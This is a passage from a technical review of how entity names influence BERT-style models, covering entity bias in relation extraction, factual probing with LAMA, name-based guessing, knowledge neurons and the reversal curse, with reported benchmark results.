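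Other measurements also show a loss, but a smaller one. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023), a RoBERTa model fell from 71.1 on TACRED to 62.3 on ENTRED, a 12% loss on the same benchmark, possibly because the search tailored the names to another model's weaknesses. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss for LUKE, from 71.1 to 63.8. The loss was larger when the test again selected difficult names. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which used a names-only classifier to choose the least revealing substitutes, LUKE fell from 70.8 to 44.4. For ordinary new names, a loss of 7 to 9 points seems a better estimate than the 25 or more on which the ENTRED paper bases its conclusions.

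### Training facts that come back

Unlike these experiments, *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2021) checks what the training data contained about each pair of names. It studies systems that have to find the names as well as the relations, and divides the relations in each test set into three groups. For some, the training data contained the same fact about the same two names. For others, one of the names had appeared in the same role in a relation of that type. The rest were new.

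These groups make up 23%, 34% and 43% of the test relations in the CoNLL04 dataset. SpERT, a system based on BERT, had F1 scores of 91.4, 67.0 and 59.0 on them. A lookup table that only repeated facts from the training data scored 90.9 on the first group, so a system can do well on almost a quarter of the test without reading the sentences. When Taillé and colleagues removed SpERT's separate vector for the words between the two names, its score on repeated facts rose slightly to 92.3, but its scores on the other two groups fell to 60.8 and 54.6.

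Familiar facts might still be easier for some reason other than their familiarity, such as simpler sentences. A second experiment controls for this by swapping the two names in a sentence. The training data contained the fact that John Wilkes Booth killed President Lincoln. The swapped test sentence begins "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth", and the correct output is now that Lincoln killed Booth. The experiment covered all test sentences that described exactly one killing, and all that described exactly one place located in another.

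| Relation | System | Original sentence | Swapped, correct relation | Swapped, reverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| Killing | TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| Killing | PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| Location | SpERT | 75.0 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| Location | TABTO | 85.3 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| Location | PURE | 81.2 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

The last column shows how closely a system's output matches the old relation, which the sentence no longer states. SpERT and TABTO matched the old killings better than the new ones. PURE, which gives its relation classifier the types of the names, made this mistake far less often, but it scored lowest on the original killings.

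A model that has learned to link the names Booth and Lincoln with the label "killing" will do worse when the names change, and it will also keep the same answer when the two names are swapped. A single learned link could therefore make a model too sensitive to which names appear and not sensitive enough to their order.

The link could have come from fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did. BERT's pre-training text surely mentions Lincoln's death many times, and Taillé and colleagues grant that the language model may be responsible. The results also don't separate swapped facts that were in the training data from those that were not. In the location sentences, the first name is usually a city and the second a country, so a model could put them the right way round using only the type of place.

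### Subtracting the effect of the names

If names add a bias to the prediction, it might be possible to measure that bias and remove it. Wang, Chen and colleagues propose a method called CoRE based on this idea. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph contains the input text X, the pair of names E, and the predicted relation Y. An arrow runs from X to E because the names come from the text. Arrows also run from X to Y and from E to Y because the model uses both the text and the names to predict the relation. The arrow from E to Y carries the bias.

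To isolate it, CoRE asks what the model would have answered without the context. It runs the trained model three times and records a score for every label:

- Yₓ, with the normal input;
- Yₓ̄,ₑ, with every word masked except the two names;
- Yₓ̄, with the names masked as well, which leaves only the model's general preference for some labels.

The corrected scores are

Y_final = Yₓ − λ₁Yₓ̄,ₑ − λ₂Yₓ̄

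The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the same for every example. Without retraining the model, CoRE tries values between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the pair that does best on the validation data.

One sentence in the paper describes a farm worker named Bibi whose colleagues demanded that she convert to Islam. It doesn't state her religion, so the correct label is "no relation", but IRE predicts "religion". The following scores are invented to show how the correction works, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2.

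| Label | Normal input | Names only | Nothing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.0 = 2.5 |
| No relation | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.7 |
| Origin | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Before the correction, "religion" scores 0.4 higher than "no relation". Most of the score for "religion" was there without the context, so the subtraction lowers it more, and "no relation" ends up 0.2 higher. If the sentence had called Bibi a devout Muslim, the normal score for "religion" might have been 7.0, and it would still have been easily the higher of the two after the subtraction.

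The table also shows that CoRE can't distinguish a misleading hint from a true one. Suppose another sentence did state somebody's religion, but in wording the model could only partly interpret, and it produced the same scores. CoRE would make the same change and turn a correct answer into an error.

On the normal TACRED test set, CoRE raised LUKE's macro-averaged F1 from 58.8 to 61.7 and IRE's from 63.1 to 64.4. (Macro-averaging gives every relation equal weight, and these scores are lower than the usual ones.) Not all of the gain comes from the correction for names, because CoRE also uses the types of the names, where available, to rule out relations that don't fit them. When Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off only the correction for names, LUKE scored 59.5, so the correction added about two points.

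They also report a much bigger gain, from 51.9 to 69.3 for LUKE, on a test set filtered to include only examples where the names-only prediction differs from the correct label. In this set, the label that the names favour most is always wrong, so a method that lowers that label's score is bound to look good. He and colleagues also found that the filter removes many "no relation" examples, so a model can score higher just by reporting relations more readily.

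On ENTRED, CoRE seems to repair most of the damage, raising LUKE's score from 45.0 to 61.7. Later tests did not reproduce this. Wang, Mo and colleagues, who include CoRE's first author, measured 61.2 with it and 62.3 without it on the same benchmark. In tests by He and colleagues on their own version of TACRED, the gains were about 3.5 points for LUKE and 4 for IRE. Wang, Mo and colleagues think CoRE estimates the bias poorly because the model has to make a prediction from a kind of text it never saw in training. A row of mask symbols with two names in it may not show what those names contribute to a real sentence.

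CoRE is a clear way to state the shortcut explanation, and some of its examples are convincing, but it is weak evidence of how much of the problem the shortcut accounts for.

### Shortcuts that don't involve particular names

Another possible explanation for the Bibi example is that the model answered "religion" because it saw a person and a religion together. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, point out that only one of TACRED's 41 relations can hold between the two, so a model could give that answer whenever it sees both. They ran a RoBERTa model on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mention a person and a religion. The model predicted the relation in 8,156 of them, and 42 of the 100 predictions they checked were wrong. If the model used this shortcut in the Bibi example, its answer would stay the same if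 Bibi were renamed or Islam were replaced with Buddhism.

Rosenman and colleagues focused mainly on a combined shortcut, in which the model checks that the sentence mentions the relation and that the two names have suitable types, but not that the relation holds between them. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", a model using this shortcut correctly gives 1561 as Ed's year of birth, but also gives it as John's. TACRED does little to discourage this because only 3.46% of its sentences carry more than one distinct label, so a model rarely has to work out which of several people a phrase is about.

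To test for the shortcut, they ran a SpanBERT model over Wikipedia and collected sentences where it assigned the same relation to two or more pairs. They labelled the pairs by hand, which gave 10,844 examples from 3,000 sentences. A model that uses the shortcut should do well where the relation holds and badly where it doesn't.

| Model | Training | Relation holds | Relation doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
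| SpanBERT | TACRED | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| BERT | TACRED | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| KnowBERT | TACRED | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | TACRED | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| SpanBERT | Question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| BERT | Question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% |

SpanBERT's 42.5% makes it look weaker than it is, because its own suspicious answers determined which sentences went into the test. The other three models trained on TACRED have the same tendency, though it is slight in BERT.

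The last two rows come from models trained on SQuAD. Rosenman and colleagues turned each relation into questions, such as "Who founded FB?", and counted the relation as present if the model answered one of them with the right name. These models did much worse on TACRED but were better at rejecting false pairs. So the same pre-trained SpanBERT can have the shortcut or mostly lack it, depending on the task data. Adding half of the new examples to TACRED's training data also raised SpanBERT's accuracy on false pairs in the other half, from 41.6% to 83.4%, while its TACRED score stayed at about 71.

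This is the strongest evidence in the section that the labelled data causes the errors, but it concerns entity types and phrases, and Rosenman and colleagues explicitly leave out shortcuts based on particular names. Their results support the idea that models learn whatever is enough to get the labels right during fine-tuning, but don't explain why Facebook and Microsoft, which have the same type, would lead to different predictions.

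### When a name is good evidence

Critics of the shortcut explanation accept that models use names but deny that this is always a mistake, since people use them too. TACRED distinguishes between a city, a state and a country of residence, and a reader who sees "she moved to Georgia" needs to know something about Georgia to choose between these labels. Removing names from the model's input removes this information along with the bias.

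The published scores for masking, which seem to support the critics, depend heavily on the model. When Zhou and Chen replaced the names in TACRED with their types, RoBERTa's score fell from 70.7 to 60.9, but BERT-base's rose slightly, from 68.4 to 69.6, in line with Peng and colleagues' result. Zhou and Chen found that RoBERTa performs badly when its input contains new special symbols, which masking introduces, so its ten-point drop is not a fair measure of how much the names help.

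Giving the model both the names and their types worked best. BERT-base reached 71.5, and RoBERTa reached 74.6 when ordinary words and punctuation marked the types. Part of this gain is also suspect. An earlier check had found that 6.62% of the labels in TACRED's development and test sets were wrong, and a later project relabelled the whole dataset as Re-TACRED. When Zhou and Chen kept only the test examples on which the old and new labels agreed, the benefit of adding types shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5 for BERT-base and from 3.9 to 0.8 for RoBERTa. They suspect that some annotators chose a label from the two names without reading the whole sentence. If so, a model can score higher on the original test by doing the same.

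Some datasets even require models to answer from names. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a distantly supervised dataset of New York Times articles, where the label is a man's nationality but the sentence doesn't mention it. Models learn to answer from names when trained on such labels, as they do with TriviaQA passages that lack the evidence for an answer. After training on this dataset, DeBERTa, a newer BERT-style model, scored 81 on it but only 26 on a revised TACRED.

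The critics' best evidence comes from names absent from the fine-tuning data. If names helped only because the model had memorised their labels, unseen names should not help. Zhou and Chen removed every test example that shared a name with the training data, which left 4,599 examples from TACRED and 3,815 from Re-TACRED.

| Model | TACRED, types only | TACRED, names and types | Re-TACRED, types only | Re-TACRED, names and types |
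|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.2 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| BERT-large | 75.8 | 77.0 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 91.7 |

If we exclude RoBERTa, which has trouble with special symbols, names still add about one point on TACRED and three or four on the cleaner Re-TACRED. The models can't have learned which labels go with these names during fine-tuning, because the names weren't in the fine-tuning data. Either the spelling of the names helps, as when an organisation's name contains the word "University", or BERT already had some information about them from pre-training.

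## The view that names call up facts and associations from pre-training

Names absent from the fine-tuning data helped Zhou and Chen's models, and some of that help may come from world knowledge, such as who was born where or which company owns which brand. Pre-training may also leave looser associations, such as the country a surname suggests. When a tester replaces one name with another, the facts and associations tied to the name change too, so the prediction could change even though the rest of the text stays the same. There is plenty of evidence that BERT stores such facts and associations, but much less that they change a fine-tuned model's answers.

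### Testing a model for facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Each item is a fact with a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns the fact into a sentence, a mask hides the object, and BERT, without fine-tuning, ranks about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. The answer must be a single word on that list. The main score is the percentage of facts for which BERT ranks the right word first, averaged over the relations.

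Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. Given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large assigns a probability of about 17% each to Rome and Florence, 15% to Naples, 9% to Milan and 8% to Bologna. Rome ranks just above Florence, so the answer counts as wrong, but the five Italian cities together receive almost two-thirds of the probability. BERT may have stored something about Conti, or it may predict Italian cities for anyone named Francesco.

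| Source of the facts | Number of facts | Always the most common answer | Relation extractor | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx (41 relations from Wikidata) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 4.8 | not tested | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD (reworded questions) | 305 | not tested | not tested | 14.1 | 17.4 |

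The relation extractor, an older system, built a database from Wikipedia sentences stating these facts, with generous help in matching the names. BERT-large did about as well without looking anything up. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace databases extracted from text.

On relations where many subjects go with many objects, BERT-large scored 24.3, only slightly better than the score of about 22 that a program would have got by always giving the most common object. It scored 74.5 on one-to-one relations such as capital cities, but there were only two of those. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT did better on objects that its training text mentioned often, but no better on subjects that the text mentioned often. If BERT were recalling facts about the subject, it would be expected to do better on subjects it had read more about. They acknowledged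 that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together.

### Guesses from the look of a name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, report that BERT-base correctly answered that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but also answered that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. They say the first answer would be impressive from someone in a quiz until the same person gave the second. BERT-base also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

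To find out how much of BERT's score came from such guesses, they made a harder version of LAMA called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The first filter removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This took out 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter applied to questions about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. For each part of a person's name, they gave BERT a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and removed the original question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses. This removed more than half of the questions about nationality and language.

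| Model | All questions | Without answers contained in the name | LAMA-UHN (both filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT-replace | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

BERT-base lost 31% of its score and BERT-large 25%. Most of the loss came from the first filter, which has nothing to do with stereotypes about people. The second filter lowered the score, which is an average over all 44 relations, by 2.1 points. But it affects only seven of those relations, so their scores fell by about 13 points on average.

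The filters remove questions that BERT could have answered from the name alone, even if it had also learned the fact. For example, BERT might have learned that Jean Marais spoke French and also associate the name Jean with French. E-BERT-replace, in the last row of the table, is BERT-base with each name's word pieces replaced by a single vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so the model has no access to the name's spelling. Its score hardly changed after filtering, so the deleted questions were easier only for a model that could use the spelling.

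People usually cite this result against the idea that BERT knows facts. But false associations matter as much as true ones when names are changed. If a model associates Daniel Ceccaldi's name with being Italian, its output will differ between his name and Jean Marais's, even though both men were French.

### How much the rest of the sentence matters

If the subject's name largely determined BERT's answers, different sets of subjects would produce different answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) with WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as the T-REx part of LAMA. In WIKI-UNI, every answer to a relation occurs equally often, while in LAMA a few answers dominate. BERT-large scored 30.4 on LAMA and 16.5 on WIKI-UNI.

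The five most common correct answers for a relation cover 48% of the questions in LAMA but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's own five most common answers covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. It kept giving much the same answers when the subjects changed. Even when Cao and colleagues masked the subject, as in "[mask] was born in [mask]", the overall distribution of BERT's answers stayed similar, with a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. They describe BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the template (the wording around the blank) suggests a set of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

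They also explain why some templates do better than others. When BERT was tested on where people had worked, the natural wording "x used to work in y" scored 11.0, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3. The second template is about birthplace, but it makes BERT favour words that happen to be common answers in LAMA. A higher score from another wording therefore need not mean more knowledge, although Petroni and colleagues had argued that their handwritten templates give a lower limit on what BERT knows, because a better wording might bring out more.

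Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0 on LAMA and 1.7 on WIKI-UNI. BERT beats this by about 8 points on LAMA and 15 on WIKI-UNI, so the subject's name must contribute a good deal, and Cao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the template rather than the facts determines the predictions. WIKI-UNI doesn't remove names whose spelling hints at the answer, so the gain could come from factual knowledge or from guesses based on spelling. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) mentions another possibility in its review of these criticisms, which is that BERT picks whichever word of the right type is most similar to the subject.

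Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, kept the names and changed the rest of the sentence. They first added a negation to each LAMA question. BERT-large's top answer was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and "Moscow" for both where Anatoly Alexine was born and where he was not born. The top answer stayed the same for 23% to 54% of the T-REx questions, depending on the type of relation. They conclude that the models they tested distinguish poorly between positive and negative sentences. But BERT's answer did often change, sometimes sensibly. For example, it answered that Lexus is owned by Toyota and is not owned by Ferrari.

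A negated question is also an imperfect test of knowledge, because BERT learned to predict what people write, and people rarely deny that someone was born in a place nobody would suspect. A sentence like "he was not born in Moscow" may well be about someone with some connection to Moscow. A separate experiment by Kassner and Schütze suggests that BERT can learn negation if the training requires it. They trained a new BERT on a small artificial world of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. After pre-training alone, it got only about 20% of unseen sentences right, but after fine-tuning on true and false sentences, it classified all of them correctly.

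The second change, called mispriming, puts a misleading word before the question. "Lexus is owned by ___" becomes "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", and BERT-large answers "Microsoft". The test includes only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy is 100% without the misleading word.

| Word placed before the question | Fall on birthplaces | Fall on T-REx facts where many subjects share an object |
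|---|---|---|
| A random word | 11.7 | 22.1 |
| A correct answer for a different subject | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | 99.5 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 98.4 | 41.2 |

The third row is close to a worst case, since it uses the competitor that BERT already favoured. The second is a fairer estimate, and even there one irrelevant name overturns almost half of the correct answers. This resembles the errors in relation extraction where a model responds to a name that the sentence mentions for some other reason. It also shows that facts stored in pre-training do not automatically override the input, since the word "Microsoft" only had to be nearby to change the answer.

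A real store of facts should also be consistent. If a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artifact, then a humanoid is an artifact. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, checked 666 such chains, using BERT's final-layer vectors for the words in example sentences. Their probe joined the vectors of two words and copied the label of the most similar pair in its training data. It labeled 72.6% of all pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When it got both links of a chain right, it also got the conclusion right 82.4% of the time, so about one in six of those chains was inconsistent. The 82.4% may overstate BERT's consistency, because the vectors for "humanoid" and "artifact" had already appeared in the two links. The study also used ordinary nouns rather than names, and its probe tests what the vectors contain rather than how BERT would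 fill in a blank.

### People attached to first names

The substitute names for people in *What's in a Name?* came with no information about who they referred to, but a first name alone can call up a particular person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave text-generating models a sentence that ended in a first name and looked at which word the models predicted next. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 99%. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%.

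The people a model associated with a name depended on its training text. The original GPT, trained on fiction, completed 7% of the names of people in the news when the sentence sounded like news. GPT-2, trained on web pages, completed 62%. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, did better with historical figures than with people in the news. The experiment did not include BERT, because it does not normally generate text, but BERT probably has similar associations, since it was also trained on Wikipedia.

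Shwartz and colleagues then tested models after fine-tuning. They wrote 26 short templates, each with a question and slots for two people, and filled the slots with pairs of names of the same gender. Then they swapped the two names throughout and counted how often the model chose a different slot. A model that treats names as interchangeable should choose the same slot after the swap.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on the templates | Choices that changed |
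|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | SQuAD | 49.6 | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | SQuAD | 82.2 | 9.8% |
| XLNet-large | SQuAD | 82.9 | 14.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Winogrande | 90.5 | 2.5% |

For RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD, the choice changed in 34.6% of the cases involving the name Hillary, more than for any other name. This fits the idea that the model associates Hillary with Hillary Clinton. But Emily (19.6%) and Christopher (18.2%) were also near the top, and neither was on the list of people in the news, so fame can't explain all of the effect.

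These results seem to conflict with those of Balasubramanian and colleagues, who found that renaming people hardly affected BERT on SQuAD. The templates are a harder test because both people are possible answers, and the model has to keep track of which is which. In most SQuAD passages, the model can use the question's wording to find an answer without having to choose between two such similar people.

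The last row of the table shows that the task data also matter. Winogrande consists of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so its training examples use many names that refer to no one in particular. The same pre-trained RoBERTa-large was about a quarter as likely to change its choice after training on Winogrande as after training on SQuAD. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that this training removes the associations, but it may only teach the model to ignore them.

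Place names can also change BERT's predictions before any fine-tuning. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Attributes and their Values*, Beloucif and Biemann (2021) gave BERT the sentence "[City] is denser, thus it has more ___ in a given area" with ten cities. Whichever city is named, the blank should hold a word like "inhabitants". BERT suggested such a word for only two, Freetown and Asunción. For New Delhi, its top three predictions were "vegetation", "forests" and "soils". The sentence is awkward and ten cities is a tiny sample, but only the city changed and BERT had not been fine-tuned, so the differences must come from pre-training.

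### From an association to a different label

A classifier does not need to have seen a name in fine-tuning for the name to affect its output. If wₐ and w_b are the classifier's rows for two labels, a and b, and C is the summary vector, the lead of a over b is

(wₐ − w_b) · C

Replacing a name changes the summary vector from C to C′, and the lead changes by

(wₐ − w_b) · (C′ − C)

If label a leads by 0.4 and the new name changes the lead by −0.6, the model switches to b. In a clearer sentence where a leads by 3, the same change leaves the prediction at a. So even a weak association that has little to do with the task can change a prediction that was already close.

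This could explain why Balasubramanian and colleagues found no names that consistently hurt grammar correction. It could also explain why Facebook and Microsoft led to different answers for one paraphrase pair, since BERT surely stores different things about the two companies. But the formula applies to any difference between C and C′. The names might differ in spelling or number of word pieces, or their vectors might differ for no meaningful reason, and any of these could also change a close prediction.

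The direct evidence therefore covers only parts of the argument. LAMA and the city sentences show that names change what pre-trained BERT predicts. The two-person templates show that exchanging names changes the answers of fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet. The claim that stored associations cause those changed answers is an inference, supported mainly by Hillary and a few other well-known names coming up in both kinds of test. A direct test would be to alter what a model has stored about a name, leave its fine-tuning the same, and check whether the task prediction changes.

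BERT lost 14 points on TriviaQA when Yan and colleagues exchanged names within the test set. This drop is ambiguous in the same way, because the exchange removed help from both pre-training and fine-tuning.

### Where the facts are and what fine-tuning does to them

Stored facts can affect a task only if they survive fine-tuning. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) ran LAMA on every layer of BERT-base. The part of BERT that turns a vector into a word works only on the last layer, so they trained a new one for each layer on Wikipedia text and left BERT unchanged. The LAMA score rose slowly at first, then steeply after layer 8.

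BERT's last layer misses some facts that earlier layers get right. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", layer 10 correctly gave Philadelphia, but the last layer ranked it 26th. On T-REx, the last layer got 29% of the facts right, while 34% were right in at least one layer. Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT contains more knowledge than LAMA had shown. But counting a fact as known if any of the twelve layers gets it right also gives BERT twelve guesses. If one layer ranked Rome first for Conti and another ranked Florence first, the fact would count as known.

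They then did the same with versions of BERT that had received further training.

| Further training | T-REx, last layer | T-REx, any layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 34 |
| Ranking web passages (MS MARCO) | 23 | 29 |
| Predicting masked words in SQuAD passages | 15 | 23 |
| Predicting masked words in MS MARCO passages | 14 | 21 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1 | 6 | 15 |

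Training on question answering caused the greatest loss of facts, but models also lost facts without learning a new task. In the masked-word rows, more training on the original task with a narrower set of texts halved the last-layer score. The ranking model kept more facts than a model trained to predict masked words in the same passages. Wallat and colleagues think this is because ranking depends on knowing which things are related.

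"Forgetting" may be too strong a word for these losses. The test detects a fact only if the newly trained output head can turn it into the right word, and Wallat and colleagues note that fine-tuning may make this harder without removing the fact. All the models they plotted had nearly the same score up to layer 6. A fine-tuned model could therefore keep many associations with names in a form that still affects its classifier, even if it can no longer fill in blanks.

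Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts. The small network that follows attention in each layer of BERT-base has 3,072 inner units, or neurons, which makes 36,864 in all. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", each neuron gets a score:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activity, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's activity, and P′ is the rate of change of P. With everything else held fixed, this integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron were off. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They repeated the calculation for about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them.

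"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. That average partly reflects the paper's cut-off, which was adjusted until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%.

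The method picks neurons because switching them off lowers the probability of the correct answer, so the 29% reduction is not independent confirmation. In a better check, which used sentences from web searches, the neurons were much more active for sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, for example, than for sentences that mentioned only Ireland (0.485 against 0.019). The 29% reduction is also relative, so if Dublin had a probability of 60%, it would fall to 43%, which may still be higher than that of any other word.

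Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same top layers as the neurons said to store facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also affected "scattered", which can go with singular nouns but is more common with plural ones. At most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form changed. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words go together, not knowledge.

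Their objection is partly about what counts as knowledge, but a pattern of which words go with "Ireland" would be enough to cause trouble when names are replaced. The more damaging point is that so few predictions changed, which suggests that no small group of neurons controls the answer. If so, it would be difficult to test this explanation directly, because that would require removing what a model associates with one name and leaving everything else intact.

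Niu and colleagues also tested a newer editing method called ROME, which changes a model's weights to alter one fact. They edited GPT-2 so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But the edit did not carry over to the reversed sentence, and the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

### Knowing a fact in only one direction

Models that generate text from left to right often have the same problem, known as the reversal curse, with facts they learn in training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" but can't identify Bob's wife.

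*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a proper test of the reversal curse has to reverse the relation along with the names. The usual summary, that a model knows "A is B" but not "B is A", can therefore be misleading. "Booth killed Lincoln" implies that Lincoln's killer was Booth, not that Lincoln killed Booth. A model with the reversal curse fails to produce "Lincoln's killer was Booth", while a model that misses a role swap fails to distinguish "Lincoln killed Booth" from the original claim. The two weaknesses are easy to confuse because both involve a pair of names in a new order.

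Researchers have disagreed about whether BERT has the reversal curse, which it might avoid because it sees the words on both sides of a blank. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT does not have it, but notes that the comparison with GPT models is not entirely fair because the two were measured differently. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found that encoders like BERT do have it.

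Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained BERT-large on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". Many appeared in both directions, which taught the model that the relations can be reversed. The test facts appeared in only one direction. They compared BERT with Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter text-generating model that was also trained to reconstruct masked words.

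| Invented facts | BERT-large | Gemma 3 with masking | Either model, first name never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |

With ordinary next-word training, Gemma 3 scored close to zero. The last column shows why BERT does better. BERT could name Daphne Barrington from the film only if it had been trained to predict her name with the film visible in the input; seeing both sides of a sentence was not enough. Two studies of BERT could therefore reach opposite conclusions if, during training, one masked the name that comes first in the sentence and the other did not.

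The original pre-training would not always meet this condition. BERT picks 15% of word pieces at random, so it has to predict the whole of a one-piece name in 15% of its mentions. This falls to about 2% for a two-piece name and about 1 in 2,000 for a four-piece name. In the other cases, some of the name is still visible and makes the rest easier to predict. If the result of Coda-Forno and colleagues carries over to pre-training, BERT should know facts about people with rare, long names mostly in the direction from name to fact.

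They also looked for signs that BERT stores the two directions together. They compared its layers' activations at the blank in "A > ___" with those in "B < ___" and found them about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. A probe could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to another fact about the same subject. They concluded that BERT stores the two directions as separate entries. The first comparison is weak evidence because the two blanks have different answers, so their activations should differ anyway. The probe could also have missed a nonlinear connection.

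Other recent work on text-generating models suggests that word order in training causes reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a controlled study from January 2026, found that models had learned inverse relations, and that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Ma and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing its training data recipe.

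In relation extraction and paraphrase detection, both names are in the input, so a model doesn't have to recall either one. A stored fact could still interfere, as may have happened when Taillé and colleagues swapped the names of killers and victims. They did not test whether the interference is weaker for pairs that a model has learned in only one direction.

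## The view that models lack a general representation of a name

Rogers and colleagues take the coreference result from *What's in a Name?* as a sign that BERT has no "generic idea of named entities". A reader who has never heard of Novell can usually follow a sentence about it just by knowing that it is a company. If BERT could process names this way, the facts it stores about Facebook or Microsoft would not matter in a task that doesn't need them.

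Rogers and colleagues attribute this to BERT "out-of-the-box", but the coreference model had already been fine-tuned on about 2,800 documents. The result therefore can't show whether pre-training failed to produce a general idea of a name or fine-tuning made the model stop using it. They also mention that probes can identify the types of names from BERT's vectors very well, which seems to be evidence that BERT does have a general idea of a name.

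Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) describe one such probe in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small classifier to label a stretch of text as a person, an organisation and so on. *What do you learn from context?* (2019), an earlier paper on the same method, gives the example of labelling "Disney" as an organisation. The classifier received only BERT's vectors for the words in that stretch, so any information from the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

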